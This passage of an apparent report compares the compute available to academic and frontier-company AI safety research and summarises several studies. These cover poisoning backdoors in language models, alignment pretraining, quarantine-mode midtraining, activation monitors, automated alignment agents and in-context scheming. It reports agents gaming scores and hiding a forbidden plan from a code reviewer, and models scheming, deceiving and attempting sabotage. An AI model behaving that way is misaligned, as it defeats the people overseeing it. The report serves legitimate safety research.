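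The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger increased the unpredictability of the model's text. On their scale, an increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

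Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make attacks less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would need more documents. For the largest model in the study, which trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the average length the team used. The 250 documents that worked made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

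The result is surprising because clean text ought to dilute the poison. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the same 250 documents still worked. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. If the number of documents needed stays constant, larger training sets help the attacker because they draw on more places where someone could plant a document.

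It also makes filtering harder. A filter that removed 99% of poisoned documents would still miss 250 if an attacker had published 25,000. But the attacker has to act first, and the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards.

The team checked the finding in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's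 public service, behaved the same way.

### What the poisoning result leaves open

The number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant while model size grew about 22-fold. This is good evidence for that range, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough for the largest models in use today. The largest open-weight model in another study on Isambard-AI has 550 billion parameters, 42 times as many as the largest model here. The trend could continue that far, or larger models could need more or fewer poisoned documents. Testing this directly would be very expensive, because the compute needed to train at 20 tokens per parameter rises with the square of the model's size.

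It is also unclear whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. The team did not put its poisoned models through realistic safety training. When it continued to train Pythia on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. Earlier research on the question is inconclusive.

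Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. An attacker would probably want something more useful, such as an AI agent that leaks data when it sees a certain phrase, and nobody knows whether this would take more documents. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a realistic harm, but copying them would require access to a company's private training data, which is harder to reach than the public web. For now, the study gives developers a strong reason to plan for small amounts of poisoned data, but it does not demonstrate an attack on a commercial model.

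Souly and colleagues do not give total compute in their main account. By the usual formula, training the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 180,000 GPU hours at 40% utilisation. The nine largest models account for almost three-quarters of this.

Much of that work may not have been done in Bristol. According to the paper's list of contributions, Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, did the from-scratch training with advice from two colleagues at Anthropic. The Pythia experiments ran on Baskerville, a smaller public machine at the University of Birmingham. The team thanks Isambard-AI but doesn't say what it used the machine for. It may have used it to fine-tune Llama or to do some of the pre-training. The University of Bristol attributes the main result to a "study using Isambard-AI", which is true but could lead readers to think that all 72 models were trained on it.

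### Do stories about AI shape how a model behaves?

Even without deliberate poisoning, a model might learn bad behaviour from ordinary web text. This text includes many accounts of AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being switched off, from science fiction to AI safety papers. A model trained on these accounts and then told to act as an AI assistant might behave like the AI systems they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

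*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. Three of the six researchers were at Geodesic Research, a non-profit that AISI has since helped with access to Isambard-AI. The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

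To measure misalignment, the team wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The team then had other models write almost 15 million documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots, in which AI systems face similar choices and act well or badly.

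The models could have simply learned the answers to the test, so the team based the documents only on the 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources. It held back another 1,503 questions, from textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, topics in the documents | Misaligned answers, held-back topics |
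|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

*Results before post-training, from Tice and colleagues.*

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-back questions. Removing text about AI helped less. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with almost no exposure to such situations has no reason to recognise the bad option, while the good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it.

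The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model was guessing rather than that it preferred to misbehave. Random guessing could not produce the 9% and 6% in the bottom row.

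The team had the resources for only one training run per condition. It varied the wording of the questions and the order of the answers, but this does not show how much two models trained on the same text would differ if they started from different random numbers. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points, but it might explain a rise of 6.

The University of Bristol makes a stronger claim in its summary, that bad role models "did indeed produce misaligned behaviours", but the results support this only weakly. They do support its other claim, that good role models had the opposite effect.

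### What survived post-training

Companies do not release a model straight after pre-training, so Tice and colleagues tested whether the difference lasts through post-training. They trained all four models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the questions again, instructing the models to be helpful, harmless and honest.

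Even after identical post-training, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

The harmful effect did not last in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. One explanation is that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But some of the harm did persist when the team added the bad stories only near the end of training.

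The comparison probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests from users, while the test questions dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. A company that aimed its post-training at deception might close much of the gap without any special pre-training. Tice and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use it to explain a small rise in misaligned answers from their best model during post-training.

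The method also lowered average scores on seven standard tests of general ability, from 49% to 45% when the team included good examples throughout training and to 47% when it added them late. It did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly harmful data, a problem Geodesic took up in its next study.

The models were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking actions. The team chose to use its compute on several small models instead of one larger model that could behave more realistically. That choice suited the question of cause, but someone would have to repeat the work on larger models before a company could rely on it.

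### The cost of the comparison

Each full training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU hours, equivalent to the same number on Isambard-AI. The team reused an existing model for most of the baseline's training, and the other three models took about 60,000 GPU hours in total. This implies about 32% utilisation, the same as the more favourable figure for Apertus. The researchers thank both BriCS and a supplier called Cambridge Inference for computing power, but do not say how much each provided.

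A version that used much less computing power worked almost as well. In one experiment, the team trained a model on 1 billion more tokens after its main training, half of them from good examples. This would take about 36 GPU hours at the speed of the full runs. After post-training, this model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples from the start.

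The late version used about 500 million tokens of good examples, roughly 0.1% of the training text. The University of Bristol probably based its statement that 0.1% was enough for a strong effect on this version, since the main comparison in the table used ten times that proportion.

The University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used Geodesic's documents in its experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues cite 2026 studies by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic on adding similar material late in pre-training. This shows that a small group's work on public machines can reach the companies that train the largest models. Independent confirmation of the original result would still require another team to repeat the full comparison, preferably with several runs of each model.

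### Can earlier training contain later damage?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give reckless financial advice may also start to express hostile goals. This is a practical problem for developers because models may learn both useful skills and bad habits from the same training data.

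One existing remedy is inoculation prompting. During training on the bad data, the developer adds an instruction telling the model to give harmful advice. The model then tends to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction, and behaves better once the developer removes it. However, a prompt resembling the instruction can bring the bad behaviour back.

In the September 2026 study, O'Brien and colleagues tried to build the connection earlier, in midtraining, a stage between the main pre-training and post-training. They invented a token with no existing meaning, then trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on documents about a "quarantine" mode marked by that token. In the documents, AI systems may misbehave in this mode for the sake of research but are safe in all other situations.

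Next, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, with an instruction that put it in quarantine mode. In some versions the advice was in German, in capital letters, in verse or in Shakespearean English. Ideally, once outside quarantine mode, the model would keep the writing style but not give bad advice.

The method contained much of the damage from the fine-tuning, but not all of it. Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. On six tests of broader misalignment, the rate was 17% instead of 41%. Before the fine-tuning, the rates had been zero and 2%. The harmless writing styles mostly carried over.

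Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, was better than the new midtraining method at preventing risky advice and did about equally well on the broader tests. The new method's best result came from reinforcement learning in which the researchers rewarded the model for dangerous advice. Midtraining on a mixture of risky advice, misuse by people and rogue behaviour by AI kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

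The new token was not the secure boundary the team had hoped for. When they told the model it was in "quarantine mode", using the ordinary English word instead of the token, risky advice rose from 21% to 51%. The rate was 43% with "simulation mode" and 38% with "sandbox mode". Words like these could easily occur in a legitimate product's instructions. A developer who tested the model only with a plain prompt would think it much safer than it was.

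Several other results make the method hard to rely on:

- It had no consistent benefit on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice.
- Among the amounts of text tested, 300 million tokens worked best. With 1.8 billion tokens, risky advice rose from 26% to 38%.
- Documents in which quarantine mode only made the AI talk about baking, or did something equally harmless, also reduced misalignment somewhat.

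The differences between model sizes may be due to tuning, since the team had chosen its settings for the 120-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the extra text had its effect because models absorb descriptions of bad behaviour more easily than the condition that restricts it to one setting. The baking result means that some of the benefit comes from having a separate mode, whatever happens in it.

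The tests were limited to single exchanges rather than long tasks. The general post-training was also small, with 200,000 conversations compared with 7 million examples in NVIDIA's own version of the model. The experiment assumed that the developer would know in advance which data was harmful.

This mainly negative result is useful because companies were already considering midtraining as a safety measure. The study gives them specific reasons not to treat this form of midtraining as a replacement for a simpler method. It also shows why researchers need enough compute to test more than one setting. A group with only enough compute to test the 120-billion-parameter model with 300 million tokens would have seen only the method's best results and might have published a misleadingly positive account.

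### Do a model's internal workings reveal more than its text?

Isambard-AI has also supported work on detecting bad behaviour in trained models. As a language model processes and generates text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which are the intermediate results of its calculations. An activation monitor is a program that checks these numbers for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers hope it could detect deception that is not apparent from the model's text.

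But a monitor may detect little beyond what is already available from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using four open-weight models of 12 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. Researchers at the University of Oxford led the study, with partners at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Toyota Motor Europe.

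In the main task, a model read an account of a personal dispute from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. It answered once without a hint and once after the user had hinted at a preferred answer. The monitor saw only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and had to determine whether the hint had caused that answer or the model would have given it anyway. In a second task with the same approach, the model reviewed a proposed code change whose attached notes contained an instruction to accept it.

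The team trained one monitor on activations from the original conversation and others on activations from altered copies, which the same model had processed separately. One copy was a paraphrase, one kept the exact words but put them all in a single message, and one added a general instruction at the beginning. If activations from a copy predicted the original behaviour equally well, access to the original activations would add nothing.

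They scored each monitor by how often it would rank a random case where the answer changed above a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| What the monitor used | Score across the four models |
|---|---|
| Model asked directly, without training a monitor | 0.64–0.80 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Model's preference for one answer over the other | 0.92–0.96 |
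| Same words in a different format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |

*Averages of five runs, from Oldfield and colleagues.*

The original activations always gave the best result, but they beat the best altered copy by at most 0.014. Most of the useful information was therefore still available when the model processed the same words again. Even a very simple measure, how strongly the model favoured the hinted answer, did well. A model that favoured it only slightly was probably more likely to have changed its answer.

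The advantage was larger for conversations in which a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. In these cases the model was presumably close to choosing either answer, so a copy of the conversation is a poor guide to the original. An average score can hide such differences, and a company might care more about a few hard cases than about many easy ones. The original activations also helped to predict how a model would react to a hint it had not yet seen.

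These results do not settle whether monitors can catch a model that deliberately deceives people. The team limited the models to one-word answers without written reasoning, and following a user's hint is a mild form of misbehaviour. Oldfield and colleagues describe the software task as a toy test. However, they added an artificial signal to a model's activations and trained a monitor to detect it, which confirmed that their monitors can pick up information absent from the text.

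Another study that credits Isambard-AI, *MoRFI* (2026), also examines the inner workings of open-weight models. It uses sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many separate features that a person can try to interpret. The researchers worked with factual questions and three models that had not been through post-training. They hope that explaining how models work will eventually make AI safer, but they did not study deception or misuse, so this is a safety study only on a broad definition.

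### Who led the work, and who needed control over pre-training?

Studies of how training causes bad behaviour need more control, and usually more compute, than studies of models that already exist.

| Study | Led by | Parameters | What the researchers had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute | 600 million to 13 billion | All of pre-training |
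| Tice and colleagues | Geodesic Research, a non-profit | 6.9 billion | All of pre-training |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Geodesic Research | 30 to 550 billion | Midtraining and post-training |
| Oldfield and colleagues | University of Oxford | 12 to 32 billion | A small monitor added to a finished model |

Souly and colleagues needed to know exactly how many poisoned documents and how much clean text each model had been trained on. No company publishes that information about its commercial models. But Pythia's developers had released its training data, its code and copies of the model from many stages of training, so Souly and colleagues could reproduce the same pattern in Pythia with less computing power. For some questions, researchers can therefore use a fully open model instead of training a new one.

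Tice and colleagues had to train a model from scratch to find out what happens when it has read almost nothing about AI, because nobody can reliably remove that knowledge once a model has it. They could have shown that good examples help without training from scratch, since adding them in the last 1% of training was nearly as effective. O'Brien and colleagues needed an open-weight model from before post-training and some of its original training text, which they mixed in to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

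The Oxford study needed only downloadable models. At 16-bit precision, the largest takes up about 64 GB, which fits in the memory of a single Isambard-AI GPU. Work like this suits a small award, but it still requires direct access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to outsiders.

In this small group, AISI, a company and a non-profit led the studies that required pre-training. University researchers took part in both, from Oxford in one case and from Oxford and Cambridge in the other, so the pattern doesn't show that universities cannot do such work. Outside safety, the University of Bristol describes a project by the University of Manchester and University College London that built over 600 small financial models with 50,000 GPU hours, slightly less than Geodesic's three new models required. Other university safety studies may exist but be little known, or may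 still be in progress, since the full machine opened only in summer 2025.

A university group could already use a Gateway award to fill one of the gaps in Geodesic's research, because Geodesic has released its models, documents and test questions. Adding good examples to the finished model takes about 36 GPU hours, and the first stage of post-training, on about 4 billion tokens, would take roughly another 145. With a little more for the second stage, each run would take about 200 GPU hours. An award of 10,000 GPU hours would therefore cover around fifty runs, enough to repeat each condition several times and measure how much of the difference between conditions is due to chance.

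## How far behind the frontier companies are universities?

Fifty small training runs can answer a useful question about safety, but a frontier company can do far more runs, and on much larger models. The size of its lead depends on what one compares. The gap in the largest model each side could train is enormous and fairly easy to estimate. Surveys give a rough idea of how much compute individual academics have. The companies mostly don't disclose how much compute they use for safety.

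### The largest possible training run

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table, estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A project using all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's GPUs at 40% utilisation could do the same amount of calculation in 107 days, so the whole machine is about big enough to train a frontier model of 2023.

Companies have since trained much larger models. By September 2025, *Data on AI Models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, listed more than 30 models on GPT-4's scale. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest known model at that time, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do that much computation.

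| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time at 40% utilisation | Time at Apertus's 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 107 days | About 200 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 9 months to 3 years | 1.4 to 5.5 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 years | About 14 years |

*Times are for the whole of Isambard-AI, by arithmetic.*

Some of these totals are close to guesses. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 spans a fourfold range, and it labels its figure for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 "speculative". But even if Grok 4 took only a quarter of the estimated compute, Isambard-AI would still need almost two years to train it.

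Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Isambard-AI would need about five years to provide the GPU hours and seven to use that much electricity at 5 megawatts. The GPU hours give a shorter time because they imply a utilisation of about 57%, well above the rates that other developers have reported. xAI may have done part of the training in 8 bits, or one of the estimates may be wrong. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected Isambard-AI to cost over £300 million (about $400 million), including five or six years of running costs, so training Grok 4 probably cost more than building and running Isambard-AI for its whole life.

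Companies often keep their training compute secret, and public estimates for the closed models of 2026 are hard to find, but the gap has probably grown. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the compute behind notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, or growing about fivefold a year. The government's target for AIRR requires growth of 82% a year.

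This difference in growth could widen the lag from about two years in 2025 to about five in 2030. When the full Isambard-AI opened in 2025, it could have reproduced a frontier model about two years old in a few months. If AIRR reaches its twentyfold target in 2030, and the ratio of training speed to the headline figure is the same as for Isambard-AI, all of AIRR's machines together could train Grok 4 in about four and a half months. Grok 4 would then be about five years old. In practice, the machines would be in different cities and use different chips, so they could not easily share one training run.

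No university project is likely to get the whole of Isambard-AI. The largest award in UKRI's 2026 call, 1.4 million GPU hours, provides a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute and a 250th of Grok 4's. Apertus is a better guide to what a public project can do when a national centre gives it thousands of GPUs. Training it took about a third as much compute as GPT-4 and a 74th as much as Grok 4.

### Chips and power

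Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a single agreement to use a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, according to Olson. That is 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. A university project that spread 1.4 million GPU hours evenly over a year would use 160 chips at a time.

The difference in electrical power is even larger. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly 190 times the power of Isambard-AI. Newer chips tend to do more calculations with the same electricity, so the difference in computing speed may be greater.

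These ratios overstate what a company can put into research, because it uses many of its chips to serve customers. They also don't show any company's total compute. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and its analyst says they have no great estimate of how much each of the five best-resourced frontier companies uses.

### What one academic can use

Most researchers never try to train a frontier model, so it matters more to them how many GPUs they can get for an ordinary experiment and how that compares with what company researchers can get.

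*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. The paper describes a "compute divide" between large firms and non-elite universities.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups' hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues thought national schemes such as AIRR could help, and urged them to favour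 research that companies were likely to neglect, including safety.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed picture of academic hardware, based on an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not spread a job over several nodes. Only 10% had access to H100s, the type of GPU in Isambard-AI.

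Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long it would take to train well-known models on such hardware. With careful tuning, four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia in 18 days, using about a third of the GPU time its developers had needed. The 6.9-billion-parameter version, the same size as the models in Geodesic's study of stories about AI, would take 170 days.

The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and word of mouth, so it may not be representative. It is also old for this field, but Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026, which suggests there is no obvious replacement.

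Newer studies mostly count the GPUs that researchers report in their papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and includes a survey of 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the number of GPUs and whether the work came from academia or industry. When they measured computing speed instead, companies dominated the top of the range.

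*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covered almost 14,000 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. About two-fifths of the papers gave enough detail for a comparison. The median theoretical speed of each paper's largest hardware setup rose from about 91 teraFLOP/s to 1,248, only a quarter more than that of a single Isambard-AI superchip. Papers with industry participation reported 85% more capacity than others from the same year, conference and topic.

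An 85% advantage is small compared with having 40 times as many chips, probably mainly because papers leave out most of what companies do with their machines, especially when they train commercial models. Academics also design studies to fit the GPUs they have, so a count of GPUs in finished papers leaves out every experiment too expensive to try. Two-thirds of Khandelwal's respondents rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments.

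Among the papers from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth had 84 to 90% of the reported computing capacity but received only 27 to 32% of the citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that a group with a good question and a few GPUs can still do influential work.

None of these studies is specific to Britain. If British academics are similarly equipped, a Gateway award is a substantial improvement for many of them, since 10,000 GPU hours is enough to run four GPUs continuously for 104 days. Priya's study of deceptive models needs 100,000 GPU hours, which would take almost three years on four GPUs.

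### What companies spend on safety

The best-known public promise of compute for safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

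OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Even if it had kept the promise, the team's share of its total compute would have shrunk with every new data centre.

No frontier company appears to publish regular figures for the compute it uses for safety. A single percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but is also part of making a product to sell. One company might count all such training as safety research, while another might count only experiments with no commercial purpose.

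Outside estimates are also of little help in working out how much AI companies spend on safety research. Epoch AI has tried to separate the cost of final training runs from other research and development costs at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but safety work could fall under either category.

This gap cannot yet be measured because the share of chips that companies give to safety research is unknown, and the result depends heavily on that share. If Anthropic gave safety research 1% of the chips in its SpaceX agreement, its safety teams would have 2,200 GPUs, 40% as many as Isambard-AI. If it gave 20%, they would have 44,000, or eight times as many.

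### Turning compute into research labour

Until recently, a company with spare GPUs still needed people to think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have more promising ideas for alignment research than people to pursue them, so human researchers are the bottleneck.

AI agents could remove some of that limit. An agent reads papers, proposes a method, writes the training program, runs it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The agent does this work through inference, so a company can get more research done by running more copies of its model. Hiring more people instead takes months, and the supply of experienced safety researchers is limited.

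Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes the company's first major test of using AI agents to do alignment research. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on it, and their best method closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for a total of 800 hours and closed 97%. Inference and training for the agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

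The agents' best method worked less well on other tasks, closing 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

Anthropic's larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

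For each fault, four agents first surveyed existing research. Five other agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program tested the model and posted its score, which all five agents could see before choosing their next experiments.

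The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises this to 85%, it has gained 45 of the 60 points available, or 75% of the possible improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

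By Anthropic's account, the agents closed between 26 and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most cases they reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the research team implemented their ideas. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not affect how well they did.

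Anthropic's most striking comparison is between the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the average human proposal, which closed 20%. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 65 to 70%. The agents had about 150 attempts and could learn from each result, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that this was not a direct comparison, and that picking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance. The study is much better evidence that agents can search cheaply through many ideas than that they have better ideas than people.

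### Could it work on a commercial model?

The August study also included a test closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. After more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

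The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison is too generous, because Sonnet 5 worked only on the ten faults in the test, while Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many others. The same kind of simulated conversation also guided the search and provided the final score, so the solution may be partly tailored to the test. Still, the result is more encouraging than the failure on Sonnet 4 four months earlier. An outside group could not have run this experiment without access to an unreleased model.

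### What agents cannot yet be trusted with

A monitor checked records of all 1,601 methods and found that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. The study reported none of the 39 as successes. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions so openly in their written reasoning.

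Honest mistakes could be harder to deal with. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves judgements that nobody can easily check. Even agents that were not trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with an error that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release the model with false confidence.

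The August study avoided this problem by choosing faults that already had good tests. Its results therefore apply only to the part of safety research in which researchers can score proposed solutions automatically. If agents mainly speed up that part, companies could make rapid progress on measurable faults and much less on faults nobody knows how to test for.

### Who gains from automated research?

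Companies have a clear advantage in buying this kind of labour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimated that an agent's inference cost about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, a million dollars would buy 250,000 hours of an agent's work or about 6,700 hours of a person's, before the cost of the experiments. A company that owns the model can also run it at cost, while a university has to pay the commercial price.

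But a university could do automated research on the scale of the August study. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in inference, less than the $1,200 that one of the human researchers could earn for eight hours. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 GPU hours. All 1,601 methods would have taken about 800 GPU hours, or 8% of a Gateway award, plus the time needed to test the models. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents.

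A group could still struggle to pay for inference, because an AIRR award includes no money. It might instead run an open-weight model on Isambard-AI as its agent, using GPU hours for the inference. It would first have to find out whether such a model could do the work as well as Claude did.

When agents can propose new methods all day, progress depends more on how many methods a group can test and how carefully it can check the results. Each test in the August study took very little compute, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that harder faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that finding them may take many long runs. If each test took 200 GPU hours, about as much as one run in a follow-up to Geodesic's study, 150 tests for a single fault would need 30,000 GPU hours, or three full Gateway awards. A company could run the same tests by setting aside 1,000 GPUs for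 30 hours.

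## What do academic safety researchers lack besides compute?

A university with all of Isambard-AI to itself still could not examine the weights of Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep them secret. It would also need people who could get its experiments running, and money for anything the machine does not provide. How much these shortages matter depends on the research question.

### Four kinds of safety question

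Some questions require researchers to train small models from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance* (2026), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. It was then hard to teach the models that knowledge through further training. AIRR time could support such a study, but a Gateway award would be too small. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU hours for one model of the same size, twice the largest Gateway award.

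Other questions require a large model, but researchers can start with one that somebody else has trained. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their study of "quarantine" mode, using NVIDIA's open-weight models and AISI's time on Isambard-AI. AIRR time is probably most useful for this kind of work, because anyone can download the model and the main difficulty is finding enough GPUs.

Researchers can learn a lot about how a commercial model behaves from its outputs. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2025), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave leading models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving people would help achieve it. Several models schemed, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A university repeating this study would mostly need money for the companies' fees. Isambard-AI could run only the open-weight model in the group, Meta's Llama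 3.1 405B.

The last kind of question requires a company's weights, training data or unreleased systems. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own training process. The model then misbehaved in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. AIRR time would not give a university those training tasks, but it could support an imitation of them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reported finding some of the same effect without a company's production systems.

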